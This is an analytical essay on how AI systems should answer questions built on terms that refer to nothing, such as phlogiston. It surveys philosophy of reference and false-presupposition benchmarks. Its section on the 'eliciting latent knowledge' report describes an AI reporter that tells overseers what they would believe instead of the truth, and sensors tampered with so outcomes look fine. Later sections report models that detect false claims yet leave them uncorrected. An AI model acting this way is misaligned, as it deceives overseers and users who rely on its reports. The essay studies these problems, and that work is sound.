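Suppose someone calls every orange, funnel-shaped mushroom a chanterelle. He has picked some jack-o'-lantern mushrooms, which are poisonous, and asks an AI, "Are these chanterelles?" All his statements about chanterelles would be true if the word meant any orange, funnel-shaped mushroom, so an AI that followed the simple version of charity would interpret it that way and say yes. The problem gets worse as an AI learns more, because an AI that can distinguish more classes will more often find one that makes the asker right.

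Naturalness has the opposite risk. Lewis meant the divisions that really exist in nature, but an interpreter can apply only its own view of what those are. If an AI's biological theory includes no class between the ray-finned fishes and the jawed vertebrates, the AI might tell the man that sharks aren't fish either, or that humans are fish. The first answer would correct a belief that is true in the ordinary sense of "fish". An AI would make the same mistake if it answered a question about giraffe species by describing seven lineages that no zoologist recognises.

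Lewis considered the objection that charity judges Karl by our own opinions, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a fair reply, and an AI has to use its own beliefs about mushrooms to know that the man is in danger. But it doesn't have to assume that he shares them. It can also use what it knows about his evidence, here the colour and shape of some mushrooms.

Humanity therefore seems the best of the three rules for an AI, with one change. Grandy told interpreters to look for a pattern of beliefs and desires like their own, because he assumed the interpreters were human. An AI might reason very differently from the people it talks to. If it expected them to notice everything it would notice, it would find ordinary mistakes inexplicable and invent unusual meanings to explain them. It should instead use what it knows about how people learn words and make mistakes.

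An AI may know too little about the asker to tell what they mean. Ishmael, in *Moby-Dick*, calls the whale a fish although he knows it has lungs. If an AI assumes that everyone who calls a whale a fish is ignorant of anatomy, it will tell him what he already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* reports Davidson's view that interpreters must be ready to revise earlier interpretations as they learn more about a person. An AI can also ask whether the asker thinks whales have gills.

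### People reading machines, and machines reading people

Most philosophers who have applied these ideas to computers asked how people should interpret machines. Dennett argued that the most practical way to predict an advanced chess computer is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains that on this view some computers are undeniably "intentional systems", whether or not they really have thoughts. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever adapt theories of reference to ask what an AI system's outputs mean. David Chalmers proposed in 2025 that researchers try to identify a system's beliefs and goals from what happens inside it, and discussed radical interpretation as a guide.

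An AI that answers questions has the reverse task of interpreting people. The closest technical work concerns what people want, not what their words refer to. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied programs that infer a person's goals from his behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is right. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest are absurd, such as that the person wants exactly whatever he does. The program also needs assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to fail.

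These assumptions serve the same purpose as Lewis's constraints on Karl. Lewis thought we could get the constraints from common sense, since everyone knows roughly how beliefs, desires and actions are related. A language model may learn much of this knowledge from what people have written, including how they use the word "fish" and what they get wrong about whales.

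## What if the AI's own model contains none of the asker's concepts?

A man might ask an AI whether the animal in his photograph is a fish. The AI might know exactly what he means by "fish" but make all its own predictions without that category. It would then have to work out the answer from what it does represent, such as ancestry and anatomy. Some AI safety researchers study a more extreme version of this problem, in which the AI's model of the world contains nothing that its users would recognise.

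### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI's predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to its human overseers. But a video can look fine because somebody has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it.

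The overseers would like to ask it, "Is the diamond still in the room?" So they add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers in words. They train the reporter on simple cases in which they can see for themselves what happened. Two quite different reporters would get all of these cases right:

- The *direct translator* finds out from the predictor's states where the diamond is, and reports that.
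- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

The translator and the simulator give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the overseers most need the truth. Nobody can label those cases correctly, so training can't favour the translator. If the overseers mislabel even a few of the simple cases, training will favour the simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

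Christiano and colleagues work as if playing a game in which one player proposes a better way to train the reporter and the other describes a situation where that method would fail.

1. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits the ninth. Someone watching might not think to check for it, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all hundred gets it right, and an attack based on physics unknown to humans would still fool it.
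2. AI assistants teach people the missing physics. But the predictor learned by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. This may be a much cheaper way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than anything resembling human science, so people may not be able to catch up on a similar budget.
3. People adopt the best model directly. A computer searches for the change to their own picture of the world that would best predict the videos, and they use the new picture to answer questions. Ideally it would add facts about transistors and keep "diamond" and "robber". In the worst case, the best picture contains neither concept, and people can't use it to say anything about diamonds.

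The third failure is ontology mismatch.

### Three kinds of mismatch

An AI's concepts may be at a lower level than ours. Where we think of solid objects, it might think of atoms or vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find this scenario useful to think about but don't expect it to happen. They also think it would be relatively easy to deal with, because people could trace how the new structures make up the old ones.

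The AI's concepts may instead be at a higher level than the asker's. It might predict how a society will change from principles about the spread of ideas, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

They worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not be anything we would call concepts. In 2021 they pointed to large language models, in which researchers could recognise some internal computations but could not recognise many others.

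A wide mismatch in concepts makes the human simulator more likely, and rewarding simple reporters may not prevent this. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking. But the dictionary may grow with every layer between the AI's concepts and ours, while the model of human thinking stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. For a large enough predictor, the simulator would then be simpler. Limiting the reporter's computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, but Christiano and colleagues could not show that this would be enough.

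### The assumption of a true translation

The discussion so far concerns which reporter the training will produce. Christiano and colleagues assume that, for straightforward questions about the physical world, a correct translation between the two models exists and a capable AI could find it without much trouble if it had a reason to. If string theory is true, it describes a universe that contains tables and apples, so some arrangements of strings are tables. Physicists already translate between quantum mechanics and everyday objects in a similar way.

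The assumption is reasonable for diamonds, but it fails when a word refers to nothing. Suppose chemists in 1750 could train a reporter for an AI that understands modern chemistry. They label charcoal and dry logs as rich in phlogiston, copper as poor in it, and bricks as having none. The translator could reproduce these labels by reporting either how much oxygen a kilogram of the substance takes up as it burns or how much heat it gives off. But a kilogram of dry wood takes up about twice as much oxygen as a kilogram of magnesium, which no chemist had isolated by 1750, while the magnesium gives off more heat. So the two translations disagree about which is richer in phlogiston, and both are wrong, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

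In the diamond case, two translations could also agree on every training case and disagree about a clever fake, but one of them would be right. Training on questions about phlogiston also penalises the honest answer, which is that no such substance exists. Every label the chemists supply assumes that phlogiston exists, so a reporter that gave the honest answer would score worse than one that told them what they already believed.

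Newton's "mass" breaks the assumption in another way. If the training cases were all stones and planets, a reporter that gave proper mass and one that gave relativistic mass would match the labels equally well. Their answers would differ by a quarter on the fast proton, and Newton's usage may not make either one the correct translation.

### What narrow elicitation leaves out

Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside. In an appendix, they say they want only "narrow" elicitation, meaning answers to questions that already make sense to the asker and have an answer that would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening.

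One of their examples is an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields. Someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The AI may have no lasting objects in its model, but it should say yes, because for the asker the chair's persistence explains why it still looks the same. If somebody had swapped it for an identical chair, that explanation would be plainly wrong.

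They also consider an AI that knows viruses cause flu, while its users blame miasma, or bad air. They think that if ten people fall ill after a party, the AI should say miasma was present, since something real produces the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should say there was no miasma. But they wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a failure, because the users' idea of miasma is too vague to make the answer unambiguous. They consider how the AI should answer in such cases to be a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

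On their suggestion, "miasma" stands for whatever produces the expected results, much as "rich in phlogiston" did for Schurz. This reading would help someone predict who will fall ill next but could mislead anyone trying to prevent the illness. In the late 1840s, officials who blamed cholera on foul smells had London's sewers flushed into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. An AI that told these officials a street was full of miasma would have been right about where people were falling ill, but would have supported the belief that led them to pollute the water.

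Christiano and colleagues think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe, people can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. They also think that once it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. This seems right about "alive" but less clearly so about "happy". If eliminative materialists are right about our mental vocabulary, the word "happy" is defective, and it could be unclear whether people are happy even though nothing has happened to them.

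### Goals that lose their objects

An AI's goal can break down in the same way as a person's question when the AI replaces the model in which the goal is defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. Suppose an AI's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by how the atoms in the room move. If the AI adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer tell which states of the room achieve its goal.

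De Blanc maps each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with probabilities, and the new state inherits their value. To find the best map, he looks for one that lets each model approximate the other's predictions. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model would have predicted. The two models should also agree about what the AI will observe.

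He tried this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map his program found was:

| Place in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 3 | 4 |

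So the AI should now stand at place 5, as we would expect. If its goal had been to stand at the second place from the left, place 2 would have full value and place 3 about half. Field would say that "the second place" partially refers to both, although the map gives more weight to place 2.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a fixed number of states. It also seems unable to recognise a term that refers to nothing, because the program returns the best map it can find, however bad it is. An AI with the goal of collecting phlogiston would start collecting some substitute, with no indication from the method that phlogiston doesn't exist. Lewis's theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't specify how closely something must fit a term's description to count as its referent.

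De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of what the AI's sensors register. That could avoid the crisis, since the definition wouldn't change when the AI's theory does, but people care about the world, not the sensors, and the AI might manipulate the readings instead, as in the vault. The problem is easier for someone asking a question, because he can ask a different one. A man who learns that there is no phlogiston can ask whether his log will burn, but an AI built only to collect phlogiston has no other goal.

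### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents* (2025), John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which one system can be sure that its concepts have counterparts in another's. They assume the two systems make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables.

Suppose someone weighs a stone a thousand times in the morning and a thousand times in the afternoon on a shaky balance. One system explains the readings by the stone's weight W, which meets two conditions:

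- Once we know W, the morning's readings tell us nothing more about the afternoon's.
- Either set of readings is enough, by itself, to work out W (very nearly).

Suppose an AI explains the same readings with an unfamiliar variable V that meets the first condition, so the morning's and afternoon's readings vary independently once V is fixed. We can work out W from either set. If W could still vary with V fixed, we could work it out from the morning's readings and learn something about the afternoon's, so the two sets would not be independent. V must therefore determine W, and anyone who knows V can in principle work out the stone's weight, however strange V is.

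A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent, and *Natural Latents* points out that one doesn't always exist, even approximately. If we weigh the stone only once in the morning and once in the afternoon, neither reading is accurate enough to reveal W, so the second condition fails. The first condition could fail for species of giraffe. Half of a giraffe's genome may be enough to identify its species, but if that half also reveals the subspecies, it will help to predict the other half even when we already know the species.

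The assumption that both systems make the same predictions limits the result further. An AI with a better theory than its asker's must predict some things differently. People and the AI would mostly agree about stones and weight, so the proof gives some reason to expect counterparts for "stone" and "weight" in the AI's model. It gives much less reason to expect one for "phlogiston".

### How different will the concepts be?

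Some evidence suggests that AI systems come to represent the world in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared models trained on text with models trained on images and found that the more capable ones were more alike in which items they represented as similar. They proposed that such models are converging on a shared picture of reality. But the measured alignment was low, about 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Similar groupings also don't establish a shared ontology, since a phlogiston chemist and a modern chemist would both group charcoal with wood rather than with brick. The models may also have learned some of their common concepts from the people who wrote the text and took the photographs.

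AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its internal activity after training. An AI may also keep concepts like ours because they save work. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* notes that calculating a cannonball's path takes much less computation with classical mechanics than with quantum mechanics.

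AlphaZero seems to have other concepts that human players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for them by comparing AlphaZero's internal activity during lines of play it preferred with its activity during lines it rejected. They treated any direction in that activity that consistently separated the two as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if examples of it improved the play of an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and this test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not account for them better than human games did.

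Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in a test of 13 of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
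| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample was tiny and some puzzles may have been harder than others. We also can't rule out that the players learned only to look for surprising moves, because no comparison group saw solutions unrelated to the concepts.

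In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a black pawn into advancing, and then retreated it to the same central square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen several moves later. The researchers found it hard to say exactly what this puzzle had in common with others based on the same concept. The grandmasters had to learn from examples, without a name or definition for the concept.

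This is good evidence that an AI can have useful concepts that experts lack and that experts can learn at least some of them. It shows little about how many they could learn, because the researchers had already selected concepts that were easy to teach to another program. It also shows little about reference failure, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters used the same board, pieces and rules. The new concepts added to what the players knew and didn't require them to conclude that anything they already talked about, such as a bishop, didn't exist.

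### New words for an AI's concepts

People could also give such concepts names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that each should learn new words for the other's. They expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, and reject the idea that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts. They grant that a long description in ordinary words might do instead of a new word, but argue that conversation would be very slow if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one.

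To show that new words can work, researchers taught a language model a word that controls the length of its replies by training only the numbers that represent the word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tested whether a model can explain such a word. Researchers trained one word to make a model give incorrect answers, then asked the model what kind of responses the word described. Its replies indicated that the responses would be incorrect, though some of the questions they tried did not produce a useful explanation.

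Both experiments involved words for the model's own behaviour, which people can check by reading its output. An AI's explanation of a new word for something in physics would be harder to check. But if an AI could teach us such a word, it could answer the question we would have asked had we known its theory. This still wouldn't tell us whether our old word referred to anything. Philosophers still argue about what Priestley meant by "dephlogisticated air", even though Lavoisier gave chemists the word "oxygen".

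### A missing concept or a missing thing?

Whether an AI has a concept of something is a separate question from whether that thing exists. Today's language models can describe phlogiston theory in detail, so they have a concept of phlogiston, but phlogiston doesn't exist. The AI that represents only fields has no separate concept of a chair, but chairs do exist, and it should say so when someone asks.

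Suppose researchers look inside an advanced AI and find nothing that corresponds to "belief". They shouldn't conclude that the AI has discovered that there are no beliefs, because it may predict what people do in some other way. If the AI can work out from its own model when people would correctly say that someone believes it will rain, including in situations it wasn't trained on, then its lack of a separate concept is no reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

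If it can't, that may be because the AI knows too little about people, or because it has found that what seemed to be one state is several, or none. To conclude that there are no beliefs, it would need a positive reason, such as evidence that nothing has the properties that beliefs must have. Chemists had such a reason for giving up phlogiston. Even then, the AI's conclusion would be only as reliable as its theory, and if the pessimistic induction is right, a later theory may replace it.

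## Do current language models notice when a question rests on a false assumption?

An AI that knows phlogiston doesn't exist still has to notice when a question assumes it does, and then point out the mistake. Researchers have tested language models on both steps, mostly with false beliefs about medicine and science rather than superseded theories. Most of the models named in this section date from 2025 or early 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

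Work on the problem revived with *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (2021), more than forty years after Kaplan's database program. The 2021 system listed a question's presuppositions, checked each against a text, and wrote the answer accordingly. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found false presuppositions in 25% of questions from online forums. The systems they tested were moderately good at finding a presupposition but often couldn't tell whether it was true. The (QA)² dataset used real search engine queries, and the FalseQA study (2023) trained models to reject questions with false assumptions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, report that the rate of false presuppositions in the 2021 study was 21%. They also checked 100 questions from real chatbot conversations by hand and found a false presupposition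 in only about 13%.

### Tests in medicine, physics and general knowledge

In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 994 myths about cancer and had a language model turn them into questions from imaginary patients. In one, the asker's 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma, her companions have told her that no treatment is possible at that stage, and the asker wants to know what to expect. A good answer has to say that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it, but the model's answer described palliative care.

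The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered without noticing the myth. After physicians checked these, 585 remained. An answer counted as a correction only if it addressed the false belief accurately and fully. GPT-5 corrected 42.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 40.0%. Because earlier models had failed on these questions, the scores don't show how often GPT-5 would miss a false belief in ordinary use.

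*Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models on 350 questions about quantum computing that contained a false premise. One was based on the false claim that Shor's algorithm can solve all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems. The algorithm actually solves a few specific problems, such as factoring large numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 65.7% on the false-premise questions and 79.7% on 350 ordinary open-ended questions about quantum computing. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 64.9% and 81.4%. Unless the false-premise questions were harder, the models knew more about quantum computing than their scores on those questions showed.

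The wording of a question also matters. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and worded each in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. A response to a false claim counted as accurate if it disagreed with the claim. Models that wrote out their reasoning first were 2 to 11% more accurate overall than the same models without it. The reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and 37 to 70% when the wording was most demanding.

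The team read 240 responses in which two of the smaller models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the written reasoning expressed some doubt. So at least some of these failures weren't due to simple ignorance.

### Knowing that it is false and answering anyway

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave false claims uncorrected because they can't identify them or because they don't mention the error. Eight models received the same 300 false claims, both alone and within a routine task that included some background, an output format and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10.0% when they were part of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, which did best, from 98.7% to 79.7%.

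GPT-5.1 could evidently detect that most of these claims were false. But a model that has been discouraged from commenting may leave errors uncorrected because it is following instructions, and the test can't show how much of the drop this explains. Chen and colleagues also measured the probabilities that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned to the words of false claims. These were about equally low in both settings, which they take as a sign that the model detected the error each time. This is weaker evidence than the corrections themselves, because unusual phrasing can also lower the probabilities.

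They then measured how the model's internal activity differed between correcting and complying, and added that difference to its activity as it wrote. The model now made corrections on 58.2% of the requests where it had previously made none. This supports the view that it already had the knowledge it needed.

In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) searched 33,090 exchanges from a Reddit forum and found 1,103 in which the doctor had in effect answered a different question from the one the patient asked. They tested five models on 100 of these and scored each response on whether it corrected a false assumption and, separately, on whether it gave the requested advice anyway. In an example based on the real cases, a diabetic woman with a red, injured toe asks how to take out a splinter. She needs to see a doctor at once, so a response that described how to remove the splinter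 failed on the second score even if it also told her to get help.

| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Gave the advice anyway | Gave the advice anyway after being told the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

Ignorance can't explain the results in the last column, because the researchers had given each model a list of the false assumptions. Physicians also read ten of GPT-5's responses that included a correction, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

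The second score suits dangerous requests better than it suits the question about the log, because someone who learns that phlogiston doesn't exist still needs to be told whether the log will burn.

Someone who asks a question that assumes phlogiston will probably ask another, and it may assume phlogiston again. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used 2,437 threads between patients and doctors. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected about 85% of the false presuppositions in the opening questions but only about half within two follow-ups. Much of this decline disappeared when the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the doctors' replies, so the models had largely been building on their own mistakes. An earlier paper on the same threads, *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi, 2026), found that one wrong answer made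 a later wrong answer 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely.

### What happens to sound questions

Telling a model to look for false assumptions can help it catch them, but can also make it do worse on questions that have none. Zhu and colleagues used a program to find the most effective wording for such a prompt. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the cancer myths from 41% to 88% according to their results table, or to 80% according to their text. On 150 questions that physicians had judged free of false presuppositions, the model's score fell from 96% to 68%.

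If 13% of questions have a false presupposition, as in the chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues checked, then 130 of every 1,000 questions are flawed and 870 are sound. At these rates, the new prompt would raise the number of correct objections from about 53 to 114, and the number of mistaken ones from about 35 to 278. This probably overstates the increase in mistaken objections, because the 150 sound questions tested were ones that language models had already judged flawed.

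Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off across several families of models and four sets of questions, and traced it to weak fact-checking. They gave Gemini 3 Flash presuppositions from the cancer questions and asked whether each was true. Without outside documents, it rejected 93 of 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Web search didn't help with these, but on simpler questions about facts from a public database, the model accepted 76% of the true presuppositions when it could search.

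They calculated that if 13% of questions are flawed, simply asking a model to answer gives the best overall results. They counted a missed myth and a needless correction as equally bad, but missing the myth is much worse for a patient who is about to forgo treatment because of it.

*RPCBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, each with a sound and a flawed version. The models objected to 49.45% of the flawed requests and only 0.55% of the sound ones, so they can catch some false assumptions while rarely objecting to sound requests. The cancer results suggest that trying to catch the rest leads to more objections to sound questions.

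### What the tests leave out

In all these tests, experts already know which assumptions are false, so the scores for sound questions also depend on what experts believe. Chemists in 1750 would have marked "There is no phlogiston" as a needless correction. Training a model to avoid what today's experts consider needless corrections could therefore teach it to accept the mistakes those experts share.

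Most of the false assumptions are also about things that exist. The woman with lymphoma, for example, has a real disease, but her family is wrong about how doctors treat it. *PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer to reference failure. It combines words and parts of words into plausible technical terms, discards any that appear in a web-scale collection of text, and tests whether models decline to answer questions about the rest. But a model can pass by recognising that it has never seen the term, which wouldn't work for "phlogiston" because that word appears in many books. Nobody has used the invented terms to predict anything either, so the questions contain nothing for an answerer to salvage.

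To answer a phlogiston chemist well, a model has to work out what he would infer from its reply. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested a related skill, reasoning within Aristotle's mechanics. Each model read everyday observations that fit Aristotle's theory, such as that heavier things fall faster, and had to derive rules from them, make the rules precise and predict new cases. GPT-5.5 passed four of five trials, Claude Opus 4.7 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro none. In most of the failed trials, the model used later physics. In one, it described bodies as "denser" in its rules, and in another it predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum, although Aristotle thought a vacuum was impossible.

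This is a small study by one author, and the marking was strict enough that a model could fail for mentioning a modern idea only to set it aside. The prompts never named Aristotle, so the results don't show how well these models would do if asked to reason as he did. They do give some reason to be cautious about having a modern model play a historical asker, since it may understand replies that a real one would not.

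### Models trained only on old texts

Questions that rest on a false assumption would be more convincing if they came from a model that had never been trained on modern science. Several such models now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares its own TypewriterLM (7.24 billion parameters, with a cutoff of 1913) with Talkie (1930), GPT-1900 and TimeCapsuleLLM (1875). *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese. Their makers trained these models from scratch, which matters because a modern model given extra training on old books, such as MonadGPT, still has whatever it learned from modern ones.

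One check on such a model is whether it predicts text written after its cutoff less well than earlier text. Talkie needs about 41% more bits to encode the later text. *Lüshi-1840* recommends comparing a rise like this with a control model's, since the later text may be harder to predict anyway.

These models have weaknesses when used to ask questions. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, trained on books from 1880 to 1914, as much better than a modern model at reproducing the style of the period but less coherent than GPT-4o. Among the English models compared in *A Language Model from 1913*, the earliest cutoff is 1875, long after chemists abandoned phlogiston. A model simulating a phlogiston chemist would need a cutoff of about 1780, and far less text survives from before then. For now, the ether would be a more practical subject, since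 most physicists in 1875 still believed in it.

If somebody trained a model on chemistry from before 1780, testers could first have it make predictions, for example whether a log will burn, whether a metal gains weight when it turns into a calx, and how long a mouse will live in the gas from the red calx of mercury. The old model would then query a modern model about how much phlogiston the log contains, and make its predictions again after reading the reply. The change in its accuracy would measure how much the reply had helped or misled it. Today's chemists could separately judge whether the reply was true.

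The two measures could easily conflict, as they would for the replies "none" and "a great deal". The test should also include replies to questions that the old theory handles well, such as whether charcoal can turn a calx back into metal, so that objecting to every mention of phlogiston doesn't improve a model's score.

A model that failed to improve might have received a bad reply, or it might be too weak to learn from a good one. Testers could check which by giving it explanations that human readers had found helpful. If an AI someday holds a theory that no human does, nobody will be able to mark its replies true or false as chemists could here, but people can still check observable results, such as whether the log burns.

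## What should the answerer say?

If a man asks how much phlogiston his log contains, "none" is a true answer, but it would lead him to believe, falsely, that the log won't burn. An answerer can choose from at least seven kinds of reply, and many good answers combine several.

| Reply | When it is true | When it misleads | What the asker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain "no" or "none" | When the word refers to nothing, on Russell's wide reading | When he draws the old theory's conclusions from it | Nothing |
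| A corrective answer: "There is no phlogiston, but the log will burn" | When nothing fits the word and the added information is right | When the added information leaves out what he needed | Give up a belief |
| An answer inside the old theory, marked as such: "Stahl's followers would have said a great deal" | When it reports the old theory correctly | When he overlooks the marking | Keep what the theory implies apart from what is so |
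| A translation into the nearest successor term: "335,000 joules of heat" | When the figure is right for the new quantity | When he goes on believing that the quantity is a fluid | Learn a new word |
| An answer for each candidate referent | When each answer is right for its candidate | When he assumes that only one can be correct | Keep several things apart |
| A question back to him | Questions are neither true nor false | When it takes for granted that the word refers | Know what he wants, and wait |
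| A lesson in the new concept before any answer | When the lesson is accurate | When a simplification in it matters to his question | Spend time and effort |

A lesson in chemistry would teach the man more than any short reply could, but he may only want to get warm.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to weigh the consequences of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of a question. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York and mention that there are others. If someone asks for the roster of "the giants" and nothing in the conversation indicates which team, the model should ask or cover all the teams.

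Both of these people know which city or team they mean. A Newtonian who asks for the mass of a fast proton doesn't know that there are two masses, so asking him "Which mass do you mean?" wouldn't help. He could easily answer the question "What do you want to calculate?"

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document for its Claude models, lets them answer some questions within a theory they don't accept. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. Anthropic doesn't count this as deception, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice of tarot, and the user can still ask whether tarot works.

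The answerer can give the same sort of answer to a historian who asks how much phlogiston Stahl's followers thought charcoal contained, but not to a chemist in 1750. The chemist has never heard anyone doubt that phlogiston exists, so he would take "a great deal" as a fact about his log.

A bare "none" is no better by these standards if the answerer can see that the asker will draw a false conclusion from it. Anthropic tells Claude not to create false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implicature. OpenAI considers it lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change someone's understanding.

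These documents describe the companies' aims, and their models may behave differently. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that Anthropic says little about how it uses its constitution to train Claude.

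### A procedure

The procedure below combines Grandy's principle of humanity, Field's rule for words with several candidate referents, and Joshi's maxim about what a listener will infer. None of the three proposed the whole procedure, and nobody has tested it.

1. Work out what the asker probably means and what he wants the answer for, given his evidence and the people he learned the word from.
2. List the candidate referents, which are the things in the better theory that fit a good part of what people use the word to say.
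3. Answer the question for each candidate. If the answers agree as closely as the asker needs, give that answer.
4. If they disagree, see whether his purpose, or the usage of the experts he relies on, selects one candidate. If so, answer for that candidate and name it. If not, give an answer for each. If there are too many candidates for that, ask what he wants to do with the answer.
5. If nothing fits, say that there is no such thing, and then tell him what he needs to know for his purpose.
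6. Before replying, work out what he would infer from the reply, and correct any false conclusion that he is likely to act on.

Most everyday questions need no more than the first three steps, because there is only one candidate or all the candidates give the same answer. In these cases, an AI should just answer. Models that search hard for false assumptions also object to sound questions, and most questions are sound.

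The weakest part of the procedure is deciding whether something fits a word well enough to be a candidate. Lewis never said how close the fit must be, and the procedure sets no threshold either. But an answerer often doesn't need to decide, because the asker learns the same facts either way. An AI that takes "caloric" to refer to heat will say how many joules of heat passed from the stove to the pot, and add that heat isn't a fluid. An AI that thinks "caloric" refers to nothing will say that there is no such fluid, and then give the same number of joules. The two AIs would disagree if asked whether caloric exists, but even then both could say that heat exists and isn't a fluid.

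The claim that a word refers to nothing is also only as reliable as the theory behind it. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever that would or should affect what the user does. An AI can say flatly that phlogiston doesn't exist. But if it had its own theory that didn't include dark energy, it should tell an astronomer searching for dark energy how well tested that theory was before he gave up.

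### Answers to the five questions

To the man in 1750 who asks how much phlogiston his log contains:

> Your log will burn well if it is dry. It contains no phlogiston, because there is no such substance. Things burn by combining with part of the air. A pound of dry wood gives off enough heat to melt about 50 pounds of ice.

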